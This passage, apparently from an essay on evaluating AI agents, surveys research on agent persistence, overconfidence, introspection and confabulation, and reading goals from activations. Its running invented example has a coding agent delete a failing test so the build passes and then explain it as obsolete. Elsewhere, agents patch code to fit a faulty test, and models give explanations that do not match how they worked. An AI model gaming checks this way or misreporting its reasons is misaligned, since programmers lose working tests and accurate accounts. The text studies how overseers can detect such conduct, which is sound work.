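The last method has an advantage because it gets several attempts. Even without it, changing the software raised success from 48% to 84%, while showing the model a plan added only 4 points compared with having no plan. On software problems the gain was much smaller, from 36% with an unenforced plan to 44% with the best method. Results also depend on the model. Liu and colleagues gave four models the same plan in the same harness, and the models followed it to very different degrees. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four fix more bugs.

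How much of an agent's persistence comes from the model therefore varies, and results for the newest agents usually measure the model and harness together. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed 18.5% of whole tasks. These results show how hard it is to sustain good work, but they don't show whether the agent kept its plan, since an agent can follow its plan and still fail a step.

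An agent may also stop for reasons unrelated to its goal. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, tended to stop after about 30 minutes whatever the task. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, worked for a median of 93 minutes, and its working time varied more with the task. If the build agent gives up on a repair after half an hour, the programmer should check when it stops on unrelated jobs before concluding that the repair was never its goal.

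A programmer can separate the two sources of persistence by pausing the build agent halfway through a repair and deleting only the stored plan, leaving the code and error messages. If the agent continues the repair, it didn't need the stored plan. If it starts looking for any way to get a passing build, the plan was helping to keep it on the repair.

### Whether agents foresee failure

An agent that doesn't expect its plan to fail has little reason to prepare a fallback. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to forecast success on 100 difficult software problems. Each forecast came from a separate copy of the model doing the work. The forecasting copy saw the steps taken so far during the work and the finished patch afterwards.

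| Model | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The forecasts fell as the work went on, but by about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the drop doesn't show that the agent noticed trouble. Forecasts rose again when the model saw a finished patch, perhaps because tidy code looks convincing to a reader who hasn't seen how hard it was to write.

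Asking the forecaster to look for bugs made it less overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts of success for good and bad patches alike. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad patches, as they should, but with so few problems this difference could be due to chance.

In Barkan, Black and Sourbut's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), the model doing the work forecast its own chance of success after every use of a tool. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on problems they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts fell instead, perhaps because a separate copy of the model made them, but the models and problems were also different.

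Overconfidence persists in newer models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on two sets of command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On the harder set, all the models lowered their forecasts, but not by enough. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), models read the logs of their own finished engineering runs and forecast their scores on hidden tests. Every model's average forecast was too high, with errors ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon.

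Training can help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at each step, using rewards based on

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *c* is the stated confidence, and *Y* is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. This rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of success is 0.3, stating 0.9 earns 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.19 = 0.43 on average, while stating 0.3 earns 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79. Training cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12 on simulated household tasks.

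However, the trained agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. A low forecast of success from such an agent is therefore better evidence that it considers the task hard than that it has noticed its current plan going wrong.

### Whether agents change course

Agents' forecasts do seem to be connected with their choices. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut the share it accepted to about half and made more money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

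Repeating a failed action doesn't show how strongly an agent wants the result. Liu and colleagues examined bugs that agents fixed only when they had no plan. In some cases, an agent following the standard plan had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then repeatedly patched the code to satisfy that test when it should have corrected the test. Under some of the altered plans, DeepSeek-R1 kept issuing commands in the wrong format until the harness ended the run. An agent would give better evidence of wanting the result if it worked out why an action failed and tried something that avoids the problem.

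An agent may also lack a fallback because it is overconfident. In the earlier build example, having the deletion ready in case the repair failed raised the chance of a pass by 0.38, because the repair worked only 60% of the time. But an agent that thinks the repair has a 95% chance of working will expect a gain of only about 0.05, so it may not prepare a fallback even if it badly wants the build to pass. The judge should therefore compare the agent's preparations with the chance of failure the agent predicted, not the real chance.

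### What the judge should record

To apply both planning checks, a judge needs the plan as the agent wrote it, the steps it took, the fallback it named in advance, and what it did when a step failed. The programmer should ask for the plan, the fallback and a forecast before the agent changes any files, and for a new forecast after each failure. The steps should come from the command log, not the agent's progress reports. The record should also note whether the model or the harness wrote the plan, and when the harness repeated it. Otherwise the judge may credit the model with persistence that came from the harness.

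The table shows two invented runs of the build agent. Both end with the agent deleting the fax test and reporting that the test was obsolete.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Plan as written | Repair the fax code, then run the build | Repair the fax code, then run the build |
| Fallback named in advance | Ask the programmer whether anyone needs fax export | Delete the test if the software no longer supports fax export |
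| Steps taken | Two repairs, two failed builds, deletion | Two repairs, two failed builds, reading the feature list, deletion |
| Response to the second failure | Deletes the test without asking or checking | Finds that support has ended, then deletes the test |

In the first run, the agent deleted its fallback without learning anything new about fax export. Nothing in the log suggests that obsolescence influenced the deletion, and the agent's aim of getting the build to pass better explains it. In the second run, the agent made the deletion conditional on the end of support before it had a deletion to justify, and it checked the condition before acting. It was still trying to get the build to pass, but the record supports its claim that obsolescence was part of its reason.

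The second agent might have deleted the test regardless of what the feature list said. The programmer can check this by restarting the agent after the second failed build, with a list that still includes fax export. If the fallback was sincere, the agent should usually leave the test alone.

Asking for a fallback may change what the agent does, because its answer becomes part of the text it reads before acting. An agent that has just written "delete the test only if support has ended" may check the feature list only because it wrote that. The programmer should also run the agent without asking for a fallback. If it then deletes the test without checking the list, the record from the run in which it was asked shows how the agent behaves when someone asks about its plans, but is poor evidence of why it deletes tests when no one asks.

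## Testing the reasons a language model gives afterwards

A programmer who doesn't want to influence the coding agent can wait until it has deleted the test and then ask why. The answer's value as evidence depends on where the agent gets it.

### What a model has to go on

If the programmer asks in the same session, the model's input still contains the task, the error messages, the delete command and perhaps the chain of thought. The model can reread all this and draw on what it learned in training about why programmers delete tests. An outsider could also read the session and draw on general knowledge about programmers.

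Two other sources would be harder for an outsider to use. The weights that produced the deletion may also let the model describe its own tendencies. As it writes, the model can also draw on the activations it computed for earlier parts of the text, which may contain traces of the decision.

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an outsider also works for language models, using another model with the same text as the outsider. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case where this comparison exposed a false success. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token, after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues found that the model's answers followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting, and that a different model did equally well when it read the same prompt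 and sentence.

If the outsider does as well as the agent, the agent's answer may still be true, but it adds nothing to what the text already shows. If the agent does better, the programmer has to rule out a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. Song and colleagues replied that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and a model is most like itself. The programmer should therefore choose an outsider as similar to the agent as possible, such as another version of the same model.

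### How Claude explained its addition

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that the model's explanation clearly did not match its process. The model ran two calculations in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit exactly. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. But when the researchers asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one, and adding the tens.

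Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. Its explanation of how it did the calculation is therefore what an outsider would guess, which in this case is wrong.

When Claude said "I carried the one", it described a step it had not used to get its answer. An agent that says "I checked the feature list and then deleted the test" could be wrong in the same way, by describing how a careful programmer would have proceeded. One could defend Claude's answer because "How did you get that?" is often a request for a justification, and carrying the one does justify 95. People can't say how they retrieve the sum of 6 and 9 either. The question was also about a mechanism, not a consideration in favour of anything, so the example is weaker evidence about reports of motivating reasons than about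 reports of internal processes.

### Giving a model preferences and asking it to report them

Researchers can test a model's report of what it weighs in a decision only if they know what it actually weighs. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, such as how much Macbeth cares about ceiling height. They then trained the models on 50 choices per character that followed these weights, without showing them the weights.

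Because the weights were random, a model couldn't use common sense to guess them. For example, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers estimated each model's weights from a new set of choices it made. In separate sessions, they presented further choices but asked only how heavily the model was weighing each attribute, so it had no choices of its own to consult. The table gives the correlations between the estimated and reported weights.

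| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and the weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model used and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights the model used and its own reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models had not learned the new preferences and could rely only on general knowledge, which barely helped them report the weights. The trained models did much better, but a correlation of 0.54 means that their reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54²).

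For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved reports about preferences nobody had instilled, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. For those preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have been introspecting. Learning to choose high ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught them to say that Macbeth likes high ceilings. The report would then be accurate, but the state that guides the choice would not be producing it. The study also covered only standing preferences in one kind of decision, and nobody asked the models to explain a particular earlier choice.

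Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied the first of these problems using open models from the Qwen3 family. They call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, which may not be true of an accurate report. Early in training, the weights behind their 32-billion-parameter model's choices already correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. So for much of its training, the model acted on preferences it could not describe. If an agent doesn't mention a consideration, that is therefore only weak evidence that the consideration played no part.

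To look for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small add-ons. Each pair had one add-on for the early version of the model and one for the late version, both trained on the same new character's preferences. They then estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns match exactly, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of the model. In the inaccurate ones, reporting relied most on layer 38 but choosing relied most on layer 49.

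This is good evidence that accurate reports can share a cause with the choices they describe. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so they can't establish this for an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model that reports accurately but scores low may be a "correct confabulator", meaning that its account is true but doesn't come from the process it describes.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

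Another approach is to change a model's activations and test whether the model detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so the model can't simply infer its state by reading its own output. Finally, the model must represent something about its state before describing it, rather than merely being inclined to produce a certain word. The paper offers only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

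Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for that word. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. It often added details that nobody could check, such as that the thought felt intrusive.

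A second experiment comes closer to asking an agent about a past action. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But the model was more likely to say it had meant to say "bread" if Lindsey had added the pattern for "bread" to its activations on the earlier sentence. Adding the pattern for a different word, or adding the right pattern only after the forced answer, did not have this effect.

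So the model used something from before its answer, not just whether "bread" fitted the conversation. This is encouraging in one respect, because a model asked about an action in the same session may have more than the text to go on. But when it accepted the word as its own, it also made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. It had access to whether it had intended the word but not to why, which is what a judge usually wants to know.

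#### Replications and criticism

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the first experiment in two large open models, using 821 concepts. Leaving out incoherent answers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 32%, depending on the layer. Neither reported one in any trial without an injection. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" in three cases out of four. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess.

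Even the detection looks fragile in light of the controls. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that *another* model had received one. At one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so some of the effect remains.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of how Gemma3-27B detects injections. Some internal features respond to the injection and suppress others that would produce the answer "No". The model could not tell injected from normal trials before it was trained to behave as an assistant, but that training also seems to hide some of this ability. Removing the activity that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly reports that models' output probabilities can show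 signs of an injection that their written answers deny. A model's report that it noticed nothing is therefore poor evidence that nothing was injected.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect changes to their activations at all. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell manipulated text from an injection. A general sensitivity to anything odd would explain this.

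Singh and colleagues also argue that better scores wouldn't settle whether a model is introspecting. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high could detect injections perfectly without representing the model's own state as such. That is a fair objection to calling the ability introspection in a strong sense, but a judge doesn't need introspection in that sense. A report is useful evidence if it reliably depends on the state that produced the action. The results so far don't meet this lower standard either. A model that can detect an anomaly in its internal state may have no way of telling whether wanting a build to pass or some other ordinary consideration led it to delete a file.

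### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

If a model's word is unreliable, researchers could try to bypass it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "thought logging", a system that would read an AI's internal states and keep a running list of its most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes. In the format Chalmers suggests, part of an invented log for the build agent might read:

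- Goal: the build passes.
- Judgement (probability 0.6): the software no longer supports fax export.
- Judgement (probability 0.95): if I delete the fax test, the build will pass.
- Action: delete the fax test.

A list of active concepts would not be enough, because if "delete" and "test" are both active, the agent could be representing either that it should delete the test or that it must not. The agent's attitude matters too. An agent that supposes fax support has ended, to see what would follow, differs from one that has concluded that it has ended.

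Such a log could reveal a goal the agent left out of its own account. It could also help distinguish a lie from a confabulation. If the log contains "the software still supports fax export" while the agent is writing that support has ended, the agent is not just mistaken. Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether machines have minds by counting any state that represents the world or sets a target as an attitude, so even a thermostat has attitudes in this broad sense.

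Nobody can build a full thought log yet, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. A probe needs examples for which researchers already know the truth, and they usually have to train a separate probe for each proposition. They can do this for the position of a piece on a board, but it is much harder for an agent's goals. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activity into millions of features. Many match concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but few seem to match whole propositions.

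Even a perfect log would not solve Davidson's problem. The invented log contains both the goal of a passing build and the judgement that support has ended, and either could have led to the deletion. Chalmers recognises this and describes a further step, "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it. Finding those links requires changing the activations as well as reading them, as in the rhyming experiments, because a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner give another example, in which erasing information about whether a noun is singular or plural makes a model worse at choosing the matching verb.

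For the build agent, researchers would suppress the judgement about fax support just before the deletion and see whether the agent still deletes the test. They would then do the same with the goal of a passing build. They would also have to check that they had changed the whole judgement and nothing else. Chalmers discusses experiments in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but did not name the Eiffel Tower when given the words "Rome has a tower called". The edit had changed only some of what the model did with the proposition.

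### Asking the coding agent a day later

Suppose the programmer notices the missing fax test the next morning, opens a new session and asks the agent why it deleted the test. The model will probably give a fluent answer, even though it has no activations from the day before. Unless the harness saved something, it has no text from that session either, and may not be able to tell that it was the one that deleted the test.

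What that answer is worth depends on what the new session contains.

| What the model receives | What its answer can draw on | What the answer is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Only the changed files | General knowledge and its own tendencies | At most, what this model usually does |
| The previous day's final report | The reason already stated there | Nothing beyond the report |
| The log of commands and results | The order of steps | Whatever the log itself supports |
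| The complete text of the session | The text and perhaps the recomputed activations | The deletion itself, if the model passes a comparison with an outsider |

If the new session includes only the changed files, "the test covered an obsolete feature" is a plausible guess. The programmer can check whether the files alone suggest that answer by giving them to a different model. If the session includes the earlier report, the agent will tend to repeat it, and the programmer may mistake one statement for two independent ones. If it includes the log, the agent may save the programmer time by pointing to where it opened the feature list, but the evidence is then that line of the log rather than the agent's answer.

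The programmer could separately test whether the agent can describe its own tendencies, since the work on trained preferences suggests that models sometimes can. This would mean asking the agent how often it would delete the test in each version of the earlier invented experiment, then comparing its forecasts with the actual runs. In those runs, the agent usually deleted the test if the build had to pass, whether or not the feature was obsolete, and rarely otherwise. Forecasting this pattern would show that the agent could describe its tendencies with some accuracy. If it instead predicted that it would delete only obsolete tests, whether or not the build had to pass, its forecast would make its behavior look better justified than it was. Even accurate forecasts would only make it more likely that the agent deleted yesterday's test to get the build to pass, because that run could have been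 an exception.

The programmer can ask the question later as if no time had passed, provided the harness has kept every token of the session, including the raw reasoning. A model computes its activations from its weights and the text in front of it, so the same version of the model will compute almost the same activations when it reads the session again. A summary of the session won't reproduce them, because it is a different text.

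The programmer can also use cases with known answers to test whether the agent makes any use of those activations. Suppose experiments have already identified 50 sessions in which removing one particular consideration nearly always prevents the deletion. The programmer restores each session and asks the agent why it deleted the test, then gives a closely related model the same text and asks it why the agent did so. If the agent names the right consideration in 41 sessions and the other model in 40, the agent is probably relying only on the text. If the other model is right in only 28, the agent's answers probably contain information that the text doesn't, and its account of yesterday's deletion should count as some evidence beyond the text itself.

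That result would hold only for the version the programmer tested. If the company replaces the model overnight, the new model may still write "I deleted it because the feature was obsolete", but its tendencies and recomputed activations would not be those of the model that deleted the test.
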